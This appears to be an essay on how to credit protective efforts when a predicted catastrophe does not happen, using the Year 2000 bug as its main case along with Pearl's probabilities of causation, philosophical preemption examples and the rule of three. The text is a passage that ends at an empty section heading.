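# Assigning credit for catastrophes that did not happen

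## What is at issue when a predicted catastrophe does not happen

When people warn of a catastrophe and work to prevent it, and it does not happen, those who did the work can say they prevented it, while those who doubted the warning can say there was never much to prevent. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the effort. Here, a "non-event" means that a catastrophe people warned of did not occur, and the "protective effort" means all the work whose credit is in question.

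A well-known case is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a machine might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) describes fears ranging from wildly wrong mortgage calculations to large-scale blackouts.

At 08.45 on 1 January 2000 the British Government Millennium Centre issued a bulletin reporting that all was quiet in the UK and abroad. Power stations, cash machines and air traffic control were working normally, and more of the bulletin was about the night's street parties than about computers. McCullagh forwarded it to his mailing list the same day (*Y2K has no visible effect in UK*, 2000), together with a BBC report that put the worldwide cost of the preparations at $300 billion to $600 billion.

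The argument over that money had already begun. In the BBC report, John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said people were starting to ask whether it had all been hype, and answered that it had not. Matt Hotle of the consultants Gartner Group said that without the spending there would have been "worldwide calamity". The US Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, had said on the evening of 31 December that the danger "was not hyped", according to Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?* (1999). The article also noted that poor countries had come through smoothly, as had rich countries that may have prepared less thoroughly than the United States.

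Other people felt cheated. Scientific American's *Y2What?* described disillusioned visitors to doomsday websites, who wondered how they had fallen for media hype. In a *Globe and Mail* column on 4 January, excerpted by Investment Executive (2000), Eric Reguly complained that the doomsayers could claim to have been right if the computers failed and credit their own warnings if they did not. He also asked how Italy, Russia, Cuba and Thailand had survived after spending so little. In a report the same day by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2000), a spokesman for small firms called the date change a great success for Irish business, while a technology journalist wondered whether companies had taken advice from people with an interest in making work for themselves.

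Before 1 January 2000, a small group of sceptics known as the Pollyannas had argued that most organisations should rely on "fix on failure", repairing faults only once they caused trouble. One of them, the Australian economist John Quiggin, looks back after twenty-five years in *Y2K*. He recalls that "everyone claimed victory" that day, and finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

### Four explanations of a non-event

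A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not harm follows. When people warn of a hazard and try to protect against it, and no catastrophe occurs, there are four possible explanations.

- The hazard was not real. Nothing was there, or almost nothing, that could have caused the catastrophe.
- The hazard was real, but luck held. The catastrophe had some chance of happening and did not happen.
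- A backup stopped it, or would have. A backup is another protection, or another actor, that would have stopped the catastrophe if the effort had not.
- The protective effort stopped it.

Luck can explain why a catastrophe did not happen only if its probability was between zero and one. The baseline risk, p0, is the probability of catastrophe without the protective effort, and the residual risk, p1, is the probability with it. Both are conditional on the hazard being real, which keeps doubt about whether a danger exists separate from doubt about how likely it is to do harm. An engineer in 1998 could be unsure whether a date fault could stop a power station at all, and separately unsure how likely a blackout was if it could. Setting the station's clock forward in a test might reveal the fault, but it would be much less useful for estimating the chance that the fault would black out a city.

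Backups are harder to deal with than the other explanations because a backup can matter even if it is never used. Suppose programmers repair a billing system, but clerks with paper ledgers would have sent the bills on time anyway. The repair stopped the failure and so prevented late bills, even though customers would have been no worse off without it.

What counts as a backup also depends on what the evaluator includes in the effort. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Willemssen (2000) testified to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, that Year 2000 failures had occurred, a few of them significant. Governments and key industries reported that they had dealt with almost all of these, either by correcting the system or by using a contingency plan. The contingency plans were a backup if the effort was only the repair of software before the date, but if it was the whole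 programme of preparation, it gets the credit for those plans too. Either definition is acceptable as long as the evaluator uses it throughout.

A large hazard is usually a collection of smaller ones under a single name, and these may fail to occur for different reasons. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes several such reasons. One fear was that embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and aircraft, would fail. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2 to 3%, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The hazard was therefore not real for the great majority of chips. In countries that had started late, many companies and utilities switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby, and the committee thought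 that this may have prevented further failures. If the effort being credited is the repair work, these measures count as a backup to it.

The protective effort has a stronger claim to credit in the case of large organisations' software. Paul Lacouture, an executive at the American telephone company Bell Atlantic, told Nextgov that its tests had turned up serious faults. It is harder to see a role for luck here, because date faults do not occur at random. But 1 January 2000 fell on a Saturday, and Willemssen considered organisations' use of the weekend to find and correct errors before they affected operations a key reason for the lack of disruption. That timing was predictable years in advance, so it was luck only in the sense that nobody had arranged it.

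The effort may also have protected people who took no part in it, which would be one answer to Reguly's question. The US Transportation Secretary, Rodney Slater, argued that American repairs had probably prevented some problems abroad, since US airlines made up half of the world's aviation. Quiggin recalls defenders of the repairs suggesting a form of herd immunity for those who had done nothing. This argument is convenient for the defenders because it counts the sceptics' best evidence as a further success, but somebody has to show which foreign systems depended on the repaired ones.

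### The preparedness paradox and the opposite error

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of successful preparation to make the danger look as if it had been small. General Omar Bradley used the phrase in 1949 to mean that a country could bankrupt itself paying for the army it needed, and the current sense became common only with the Covid-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different idea, the "prevention paradox", in 1981. He meant that most cases of a disease may come from the many people at low or moderate risk rather than the few at high risk.

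Thomas (2017), by Martyn Thomas, who led Year 2000 services internationally for the consultants Deloitte & Touche, recalls that nothing seemed to happen, and that the feeling then grew that the problem was a myth or a scam by greedy consultants. David Eddy, a programmer widely regarded as having coined the term "Y2K", was still sore about this when he told Winter, in *Separating Hype from Reality*, that he would bet most people outside the trade would call the whole thing a hoax. In his view, nothing bad had happened because so many people had worked so hard. The same mistake can lead people to build houses behind a levee, because it has kept the plain dry for years and they have come to think of the land as free of floods.

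The opposite error is to take any non-event as proof that the effort to prevent it worked. Koskinen came close to this in an interview of 18 January 2000, published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He said the quiet date change was a sign that the repairs had succeeded, not that the problem had been slight. But the date change would also have been quiet if the problem had been slight.

Koskinen told Winter that some computers nobody had repaired stopped working on New Year's Day, which is better evidence than the man on the train had. Failures in unprotected systems can begin to distinguish a danger that people averted from one that never existed, whereas the absence of failures in protected systems cannot, at least not alone.

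The preparedness paradox does not excuse every failed forecast, a limit that defenders of a protective effort tend to overlook. Most warnings are about what will happen if nobody acts. Koskinen flew to New York on the evening of 31 December to show his confidence in the repairs, and he told Uenuma twenty years later that he would have stayed on the ground "if nobody had done anything". His safe landing does not count against the warning, since people had acted. Other forecasts took the repair work into account and still predicted trouble. Quiggin recalls official advisories against travel to Italy and Russia, on the view that repairs outside the English-speaking world had come too late or not at all. Those forecasts failed, and the paradox does not by itself excuse them. The Senate committee offered the partial excuse that forecasters may have underestimated how much repair work the late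 starters did in the last two months of 1999.

### Three questions about the same effort

People who argue about a catastrophe that did not happen are often answering different questions. One is whether the effort to prevent it was reasonable, given what people knew at the time and what it cost. Another is whether the effort lowered the risk. The third is whether the catastrophe would have happened without the effort.

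Suppose a family fits a smoke alarm to prevent a catastrophe, a death by fire, and then lives in the house for ten years without a fire. Buying the alarm was reasonable, because it cost little and might have saved a life. It also lowered the risk. To use invented figures, the chance of a fatal fire over those ten years might have been 1 in 1,000 without the alarm (the baseline risk) and 1 in 2,000 with it (the residual risk). The difference, also 1 in 2,000, is the expected risk reduction, meaning the fall in the probability of catastrophe due to the effort, judged before anyone knows the outcome. The alarm turned out to make no difference, because there was never any smoke for it to detect, but few people would say the family had wasted its money.

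Small changes to the story change the answers.

| What happened | Reasonable decision? | Lowered the risk? | Made the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm works; no fire in ten years | Yes | Yes | No |
| The alarm has a hidden defect; no fire in ten years | Yes | No | No |
| The alarm wakes the family in a fire that would have killed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The alarm wakes the family in a fire, but a neighbour was about to wake them in time | Yes | Yes | No |
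| The family spends the rent on twenty alarms because of a dream, and one wakes them in a fire that would have killed them | No | Yes | Yes |

Buying the defective alarm was still sensible, because the buyers had no way of knowing about the defect. The neighbour is a backup. A foolish decision saved the family with the dream, and under a rule that gave credit only for results, that family would deserve more praise than the family that never had a fire.

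The parties to the Year 2000 argument mixed these questions. The Senate committee judged the spending justified because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real and that inaction was too dangerous. This defends the decision to spend, and the later finding that very few chips were faulty does not refute it. Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare*, held that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. He was judging the results, so he and the committee could both be right. The two sides also disagreed about the decision, however, since the Pollyannas had said before the date that fix on failure would be enough for most systems. That disagreement should be judged on the information available in 1998 and 1999, not on how little went wrong at New Year.

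The defenders' claims differed in strength. Koskinen testified in early 2000, as quoted by Newsday two decades later, that everyone he knew on the work believed they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". Avoiding a risk means lowering the probability of failure, which people can do without preventing any actual failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, made the larger claim that the fault would have "significantly disrupted everyday life" in many parts of the world if nobody had dealt with it. This claim is about what would have happened without the work, so evidence that the decision to do the work was prudent does not establish it.

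The family with the smoke alarm knows whether there was a fire. With a large hazard, nobody may know, even years later, whether the catastrophe was coming, so we can only give a probability that the effort to prevent it made the difference. This is the probability that the catastrophe would have happened without the effort, given that the effort was made and the catastrophe did not happen. It can be quite different from the expected risk reduction. In the house that never caught fire, the alarm had reduced the risk by 1 in 2,000, but the probability that it had saved anyone was zero.

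## Calculating what a non-event shows

The family with the smoke alarm needed only two numbers, the baseline risk and the residual risk, because nobody doubts that houses catch fire. When people dispute the danger itself, an evaluator needs a third number, q, which is the probability that the hazard is real. If the hazard is not real, there is no catastrophe with or without the protective effort. If it is real, the effort lowers the probability of catastrophe from p0 to p1. The expected risk reduction is therefore:

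q(p0 − p1)

Suppose engineers warn that a fault may black out a country's power grid on a certain date. An informed observer puts the probability that the fault exists (q) at 0.5. If the fault exists, the observer estimates, the probability of a blackout is 0.5 without repairs (p0) and 0.1 with them (p1). The expected risk reduction is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.20. The government pays for the repairs, and the date passes without a blackout.

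To find the probability that the repairs made the difference, imagine 200 countries in the same position, all of which make the repairs. The fault exists in 100 of them. Without repairs, 50 of those 100 would have had a blackout. With repairs only 10 do, so the repairs have saved 40 countries, provided they caused no blackouts of their own. The lights stay on in 190 countries, for these reasons:

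| Why the lights stayed on | Countries | Share of the 190 |
|---|---|---|
| There was no fault | 100 | 53% |
| There was a fault, but luck would have held without repairs | 50 | 26% |
| The repairs prevented a blackout | 40 | 21% |

A government whose lights stay on cannot tell which row it belongs to. The probability that its repairs made the difference is 40 out of 190, or about 0.21. In general, it is the share of cases that the effort saves, divided by the share in which no catastrophe occurs:

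q(p0 − p1) / (1 − q p1)

The two answers, 0.20 and 0.21, are close because the lights were very likely to stay on once the government had made the repairs. In other cases they can be far apart. If a treatment saves one in five patients from a disease that otherwise always kills, each patient's expected risk reduction is also 0.20, but the probability that a survivor owes their life to the treatment is 1.

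### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from a result in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl defined the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. A court needs this probability to decide whether a drug killed a particular patient. In the formula, the cause is the protective effort and the outcome is the non-event.

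Pearl showed that, under two assumptions, the probability of necessity is the difference between the outcome's probability with the cause and its probability without the cause, divided by its probability with the cause. A non-event has probability 1 − q p1 with the effort and 1 − q p0 without it. The difference is q(p0 − p1), and dividing it by 1 − q p1 gives the formula above.

The more important assumption is that the effort never itself causes the catastrophe. Pearl calls this monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", because they usually study harmful exposures and assume that these never protect anybody. For the power grid, it means that the repairs did not cause a blackout in any country that would otherwise have avoided one. Assuming only that the repairs lower the risk in every country is weaker, and Pearl cites a proof by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland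 that an assumption of this kind is not enough to determine the answer.

The other assumption, exogeneity, is that whether people made the effort was unrelated to how much danger they were in or how much the effort would help them. It fails if the people in the most danger are the most likely to protect themselves.

Pearl was interested in the legal standard that a plaintiff must show causation to be "more probable than not". Few protective efforts could meet it. The probability of necessity exceeds one half only if the non-event is more than twice as likely with the effort as without it, so the catastrophe must have been more likely than not if nobody acted. A programme that completely removes a one-in-ten danger has a probability of only 0.1 of having made the difference.

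Pearl also defined a "probability of sufficiency". For a government that refused to make the repairs and then had a blackout, this is the probability that the repairs would have prevented it. Of the 50 countries that would have had blackouts without repairs, the repairs would have saved 40, so the probability is 0.8. For a government that made the repairs and had no blackout, the probability that the repairs were needed is only 0.21. This difference suggests one reason why it is easier to blame a government for neglect than to thank it for prevention.

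### When the assumptions fail

Tian and Pearl (2000), in a second paper titled *Probabilities of causation*, worked out what an evaluator can still conclude without these assumptions. If the effort might sometimes cause the catastrophe, but exogeneity holds, Pearl's formula gives the lowest possible answer. The highest is the probability of catastrophe without the effort divided by the probability of a non-event with it, or 1 if that is smaller. For the power grid, the range is 0.21 to 0.26. At the top of the range, the repairs saved all 50 countries that were heading for a blackout and caused all 10 blackouts that did occur, in countries that would otherwise have been fine. Counting blackouts cannot rule this out, because 10 of the repaired countries have one either way.

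Failures of exogeneity can cause larger errors. Suppose 100 firms repair their computers and 100 do not, and 5 in each group fail. If the firms that made repairs were the ones with the most to lose, perhaps 25 of them would have failed without repairs. The repairs then saved 20 of the 95 that survived, so the probability that they made the difference for any one survivor is again 0.21. A critic who compared only the two groups' failure rates would get zero and might conclude that the repairs were useless. The same problem arises with Eric Reguly's question about Italy and Russia, since countries with less to lose may have spent less.

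Tian and Pearl give a formula for correcting this error. It requires an estimate of how many firms would have failed if none had made repairs, which usually has to come from a randomized experiment. The correction still assumes that repairs never cause harm. Without either assumption, experimental or observational data alone leave the answer anywhere between 0 and 1, but combining the two can narrow the range a great deal.

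Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 in every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in every 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug is nearly harmless. Pearl's formula, applied to the experiment alone, gives a probability of 0.125 that the drug was responsible. Outside the experiment, 2 out of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, against 28 out of 1,000 who did not choose it. If none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 would have died at the experiment's rate, and the deaths among those who avoided it account for all 28. Both patients who died after taking the drug would therefore have lived without it, so the probability that it was responsible is 1. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the figures, but the example shows that a court can go badly wrong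 by relying on even a well-run experiment if the people in the case differ from the people in the experiment.

There is no experiment for most catastrophes. An evaluator may still know enough about the mechanism to defend an assumption, such as that correcting a date in a payroll program would not black out a city. It may also be possible to group similar cases. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculates the bounds within each group and then combines them, which gives a narrower range than Tian and Pearl's without further assumptions. For the Year 2000 problem, this would mean assessing embedded chips separately from banks' software. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove exact formulas for the bounds when both the effort and the outcome can take many values, such as a partial repair followed by a short blackout.

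### What people can learn about the hazard

The observer initially thought there was a 0.50 probability that the fault was real. Of the 190 repaired countries where the lights stayed on, 90 had the fault, so the observer should lower that probability to 90/190, or 0.47. Without repairs, the lights would have stayed on in 150 of the 200 countries. Of those 150, 50 had the fault, so the observer should then lower the probability to 50/150, or 0.33.

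If the repairs had been perfect, so that p1 was zero, the lights would have stayed on in all 200 countries whether or not they had the fault, and the observer's belief would have stayed at 0.50. The better the protection, the less anyone can learn about the hazard from a non-event.

In the argument over the Year 2000 problem, for example, Quiggin recalled that everyone claimed victory on 1 January 2000. But someone who had started undecided and thought the repairs were good should hardly have moved towards either side.

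People can learn more from evidence other than the outcome. Suppose the engineers build a copy of the grid's control system, set its clock forward and see it fail, and that such a failure is eight times more likely if the fault is real than if it is not. After the date passes without incident, the odds that the fault was real are 90 to 100. The failed test multiplies those odds by eight, giving 720 to 100, and the observer's belief rises from 0.47 to about 0.88.

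The probability that the repairs made the difference also rises, but by less. Among the 90 countries that had the fault and no blackout, the repairs prevented a blackout in 40, or 44%. Multiplying 0.44 by the 0.88 probability that the fault existed gives about 0.39. This assumes that the test is evidence only of whether the fault exists, not of how likely it is to cause a blackout. Even proof that the fault was real would only raise the figure to 0.44, because the other 50 countries would have avoided a blackout without repairs. An evaluator who is already fairly sure that a hazard was real should therefore stop testing for it and investigate how often it would have done harm.

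### When somebody else would have stepped in

Now suppose private companies were ready to make the repairs if the government did not, and would have prevented half of the blackouts. This lowers the baseline risk from 0.5 to 0.25 and the expected risk reduction to 0.075. Without the failed test, the probability that the government's repairs made the difference falls from 0.21 to about 0.08.

That figure depends on the assumption that the effort never causes the catastrophe, which is doubtful here, since the companies stood down because the government acted. They might have succeeded in some of the 10 countries where the government's repairs failed. If so, the government caused the blackouts in those countries by displacing them. Tian and Pearl's bounds give a range of 0.08 to 0.13. If the companies' chance of success was independent of the government's, the answer is about 0.11. An evaluator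 who lowers the baseline risk to allow for a backup should therefore also ask whether the effort stopped the backup from acting.

Some of the government's repairs will have prevented a blackout that the companies would have prevented anyway. Nobody would have been worse off without those repairs, and philosophers disagree about whether the repairs deserve credit. In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins discusses a catcher who stops a ball heading for a window, when a wall in front of the window would have stopped it anyway. One view is that the catcher did not save the window, because it was never going to break. An evaluator who credits an effort only for the difference it made has to accept this view.

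The opposing view is that the catcher stopped the ball, since something must have stopped it and it never reached the wall. Its defenders can point out that "it would have happened anyway" is a poor test of causation in general. Collins's later survey, *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she does not. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her throw. The philosopher David Lewis had defended the link between causes and counterfactuals since his student days, but in *Causation as Influence* (2004) he accepted that the simplest version of it fails.

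Stephen Yablo's repair, as Collins explains it, is to hold fixed the fact that the backup did not act. Given that Billy never threw, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown. Similarly, given that the wall never touched the ball, the window's survival depended on the catcher. But it is difficult to decide which facts to hold fixed. Suppose Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she sees it and takes cover in time. If we hold the explosion fixed, Suzy survived because Billy had planted a bomb for her to notice, so he gets the credit for saving her. Yablo adds a further condition to exclude such cases, but Collins thinks it leaves important terms unexplained.

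A third view is that the answer depends on the kind of backup. Many people are more willing to say that the first catcher saved the window when the backup is a second catcher instead of a wall. A simple explanation is that a person is more likely than a wall to let the ball through. If so, the calculation already accounts for this difference, because an unreliable backup leaves some baseline risk for the first catcher to reduce.

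Talbert (2012) goes further in *Praise and Prevention* and argues that a person can deserve praise for preventing something that had no chance of happening. In one of his examples, a player blocks a basketball shot that a force field would have stopped anyway. The player prevented a basket if the force field would have switched on only when the ball came near, but if it was on all along, the player merely kept the ball from hitting it. By this standard, the programmers who repaired the billing system deserve credit despite the clerks with their ledgers.

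These views are easier to reconcile once we know what the credit is for. Talbert asks whether a person deserves praise, and it seems harsh to think less of the catcher because of a wall. Somebody deciding whether to pay for a second catcher should care only about the difference the second catcher would make, which is none if the wall is reliable.

Crediting an effort only for the difference it made can still go wrong when either of two efforts would have been enough to prevent the catastrophe. Neither made a difference by itself, so an evaluator who assesses them separately gives no credit to either, even though the catastrophe would have happened if neither had been made. Assessing them together fixes this. If the protective effort includes the companies as well as the government, the baseline risk returns to 0.5 and the probability that the effort made the difference to 0.21.

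### Long quiet records

The power grid faced its danger once, but other hazards are present every year. People often take a long record without a catastrophe as proof that the danger was small or that the protection is working. Doctors have the same problem with a new operation that has not yet killed anybody. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death that they could use a simple calculation to find how high the risk might still be.

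The method is the "rule of three", which Eypasch and colleagues credit to the statistician Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. At that limit, the chance of seeing no events in n trials is only about 5%. If the event has probability p in each trial, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate much above 3%, but cannot rule out 2%.

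Under this rule, only a very long record can show that a catastrophe is rare. Fifty years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one.

Showing from such a record that an effort has reduced the risk is harder still. Suppose a safety programme claims to have cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Fifty quiet years have a probability of about 61% if the programme did nothing and 78% if its claim is true, so they are very weak evidence that it worked. Quiet years also provide little evidence about a hazard if the protection against it is good, as when a levee holds back floods. Suppose a hazard, if real, causes disaster in 1 unprotected year in 100, but only 1 protected year in 1,000. Someone who initially gives it a 0.5 probability of being real should lower that to 0.38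 after fifty quiet years without protection, but only to 0.49 after fifty with it.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and the risk is constant, and catastrophes often break both conditions. Thousands of computers passed through midnight on 1 January 2000, but many ran the same software, so they were not thousands of independent trials. A record from the early years of a technology may also be of little use for estimating the risk once far more people depend on it.

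The value 3/n is the largest risk that fits the record reasonably well. Much smaller values fit better, so 3/n is a poor estimate of the risk, even though it seems cautious. *The First Positive* describes a medical test that gave no false positives in 13,000 results. If the false-positive rate were at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% of positive results would be correct, whereas all of them would be correct if the rate were zero.

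A defender of a protective effort who substitutes the upper limit for p0 will exaggerate the benefit in the same way. Using several such limits in one calculation exaggerates it further because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, their pessimism compounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says it is better to be "candid than conservative", which means starting from everything already known about the risk and reporting the whole range of remaining uncertainty. For a catastrophe that has never happened, most of that knowledge has to come from studying how the hazard works, because the record is too short to estimate the risk by counting events.

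## Testing whether the danger was real: the Year 2000 bug

Engineers could study how the Year 2000 bug worked before it did any harm, because they knew which date would trigger it and could set a computer's clock forward to that date.

The bug affected programs that stored years as two digits. To find a customer's age, such a program would subtract the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1960, it would get 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. Sorting by date would put records from 2000 ahead of those from 1999, and an expiry check in 1999 would treat a card valid until 2000 as almost a century out of date.

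*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several related faults. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, which could make their programs fail in 1999. Others knew that century years are not normally leap years but forgot that those divisible by 400 are, so they left out 29 February 2000. Many personal computers stored the century separately from the year, and it stayed at 19 until somebody changed it, which turned 2000 into 1900. Their operating system rejected any date before 1980 and set the clock to a date in 1980 instead.

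Programmers had two main ways to repair old software. Expanding every year to four digits was more reliable, but it meant changing all the programs, files and databases that exchanged dates, often across several companies. "Windowing" kept the two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but programmers could easily overlook a place that needed the rule, and the repair would stop working when the window ended.

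### Setting the clock forward

In mid-1997 Chrysler closed its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks there to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also stopped working, so the company could not have paid its staff. Thomas takes this account from a 1999 advisory by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which quoted Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton.

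A test like this removes the protection and exposes the plant to the hazard under controlled conditions. Chrysler's test showed that its systems had the fault, but not how much harm the fault would have done in January 2000. Staff might have wedged the doors open and written down their hours on paper while somebody repaired the system.

One plant also could not show how common such faults were. The same advisory reported a more useful test by the food company Kraft, which checked 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run its production lines. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates, and 4% of those had faults, which makes about three faulty controllers. Kraft considered every controller critical because it would have to destroy any food that a faulty one might have undercooked. Faults were rare but still worth looking for, and Kraft could not have found them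 without checking all the controllers.

Thomas lists more alarming results. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP Exploration told Thomas's own consultants that a single error they found on its oil platforms had justified its whole Year 2000 programme. These examples come from press reports and from people who sold or managed repairs, and they include only cases where something went wrong. They show that serious faults existed, but only a count like Kraft's, which includes the machines that passed, can show how rare they were. The reactor also failed in the way its designers would have wanted, since, as Quiggin points out, engineers build critical equipment to go into its safest state when it fails, as level-crossing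 gates drop when the power goes off.

For embedded chips, by contrast, later tests found a much lower failure rate than earlier figures had suggested. A 1998 British government brochure, which Thomas cites, said that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in the world and that around 5% had failed tests, rising to between 50% and 80% for the more sophisticated ones. After tests in late 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported a failure rate of 0.001%. At that rate, about 70,000 of the 7 billion systems would have failed, compared with at least 140 million at the earlier rate of 2 to 3%.

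The committee gave the new rate without the test results behind it. Part of the fall may also come from how failure was defined, since a chip can fail a compliance test by displaying the wrong year and still do its job. But Quiggin gives an independent reason to expect a low rate: a device loses its date whenever somebody changes its battery, so one that depended on the right date would have failed long before 2000.

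The same kind of test showed that the danger to some factory and office systems was real and that most of the supposed danger to chips was not. The two results are compatible because most chips never use a date. A tenth of Kraft's controllers did use one, and the fault rate across all its controllers was about 360 times the committee's figure for chips in general. An evaluator who relied on the average would have missed the faults in these controllers.

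These tests could not cover some systems. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, describes asking contacts in the electricity industry where the danger lay. Some told him that the central systems would be easy to repair, but that the meters and switchgear in remote substations would be impossible to finish in time. Others told him the reverse, because nobody could test a large power-dispatching system in advance. Setting one machine's clock forward also does not show what happens when thousands of connected machines fail together.

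### Failures before and after the date

Programs that handled future dates could run into the bug before the year 2000. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank whose computer security manager noticed that its new accounting package used two-digit years. The package would fail in stages, starting with 180-day deposits 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary current accounts. The bank installed it anyway and later spent a fortune on repairs.

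Other organisations learned that the danger was real when their systems failed. Thomas describes an insurer that sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In the last days of 1999, some of the card terminals that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

On 31 December 1996 a control system at an aluminium plant calculated the date by subtracting the days already counted from 366, got zero, and shut down, damaging equipment. The fault came from the leap year, not from two-digit years, but it showed that a date error could do physical harm. News of the failure allowed staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, to prevent it there with a manual override.

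These early failures were common. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, quoted by Quiggin, cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Defenders of the repairs can use this figure to argue that the fault was widespread, while sceptics can use it to argue that companies could deal with the fault when it appeared.

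The date change came close to being an experiment, because some users of a program had installed the repair and others had not. The Senate committee's list of failures includes merchants who charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings where nobody had installed the supplier's upgrade. Comparing users of the same program avoids most of the problems of comparing countries, since the main difference between those users is the repair. The committee warned, however, that it could not verify every incident or attribute each one to the date change.

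Some repairs caused failures. Thomas reports that a mistaken repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also describes an Australian utility that replaced its systems badly, could no longer send out accurate bills and ran out of money, so the state government had to rescue it. Pearl's formula assumes that an effort never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. That assumption was therefore false for individual organisations, but it is easier to defend for a national catastrophe, because none of these mistakes came near to causing one.

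Most of the failures after 1 January were brief. The chocolate maker Godiva lost all its systems, including the cash registers in its New York store, and had them working again within three hours. The worst case that Thomas reports involved PathLAN, software used by nine British hospitals. From January 2000, it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and the hospitals told some women at high risk that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure, and people are much more likely to notice a dead cash register than a plausible wrong number.

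### Comparing the protected with the less protected

Quiggin, who argued against the spending, reasoned that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, those who made fewer should have suffered more. His main example is Italy, which most observers considered the least prepared of the developed countries. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of repair thought even that work inadequate. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Yet Europe was plainly working normally by the time midnight approached New York, and the small businesses and schools that had made no repairs had few problems when they reopened. Quiggin concluded that repairing systems only after they failed would have been enough, except for a few critical systems that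 had to run continuously.

Anderson had reached a similar conclusion about small organisations before 2000. Cambridge University consisted of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which he considered a good sample of small and medium-sized enterprises. Between them they treated patients, ran particle accelerators, flew aircraft and served meals. In 1998 the university asked them to list their systems and either test each one or ask its supplier whether it would work. Most systems were fine. Many of the others only needed their date reset in January, and some would fail in ways that did not matter to their users. The university had to replace a few, including three intruder alarms and several laboratory instruments. Anderson found no fault that would have seriously affected the university's operations if everybody had ignored it until January 2000. One department asked for a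 new microwave oven, and he thought departments were more likely to have exaggerated their problems than hidden them.

Anderson's survey is better evidence than a comparison of countries made afterwards, because he examined the systems themselves and published on 11 December 1999, when he could still have been proved wrong. Its evidence is limited, however, because suppliers had already delivered software patches for the university's most expensive vulnerable equipment, such as its NMR scanners, so the university was benefiting from other people's repairs.

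Quiggin's other argument is based on the fact that nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. The Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore also zero, even without further repairs. This estimate is reasonable but less certain than it sounds. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with an expected number of up to about three in 1999, and therefore with five or six critical failures in 2000.

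More importantly, most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, according to Thomas, so a quiet 1999 was mainly evidence about the risk that remained after those repairs. Quiggin could reply that some badly prepared organisations had also started their 2000 financial year without trouble, but they were a minority of those he was counting. His argument is much stronger as a reason to stop spending in mid-1999 than as a reason never to have started. The same evidence partly reassured Thomas, who recalls in Columbia Engineering's oral history of the bug that he was fairly confident by late 1999 because failures had not been increasing, although he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

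### How spillovers spoil the comparison

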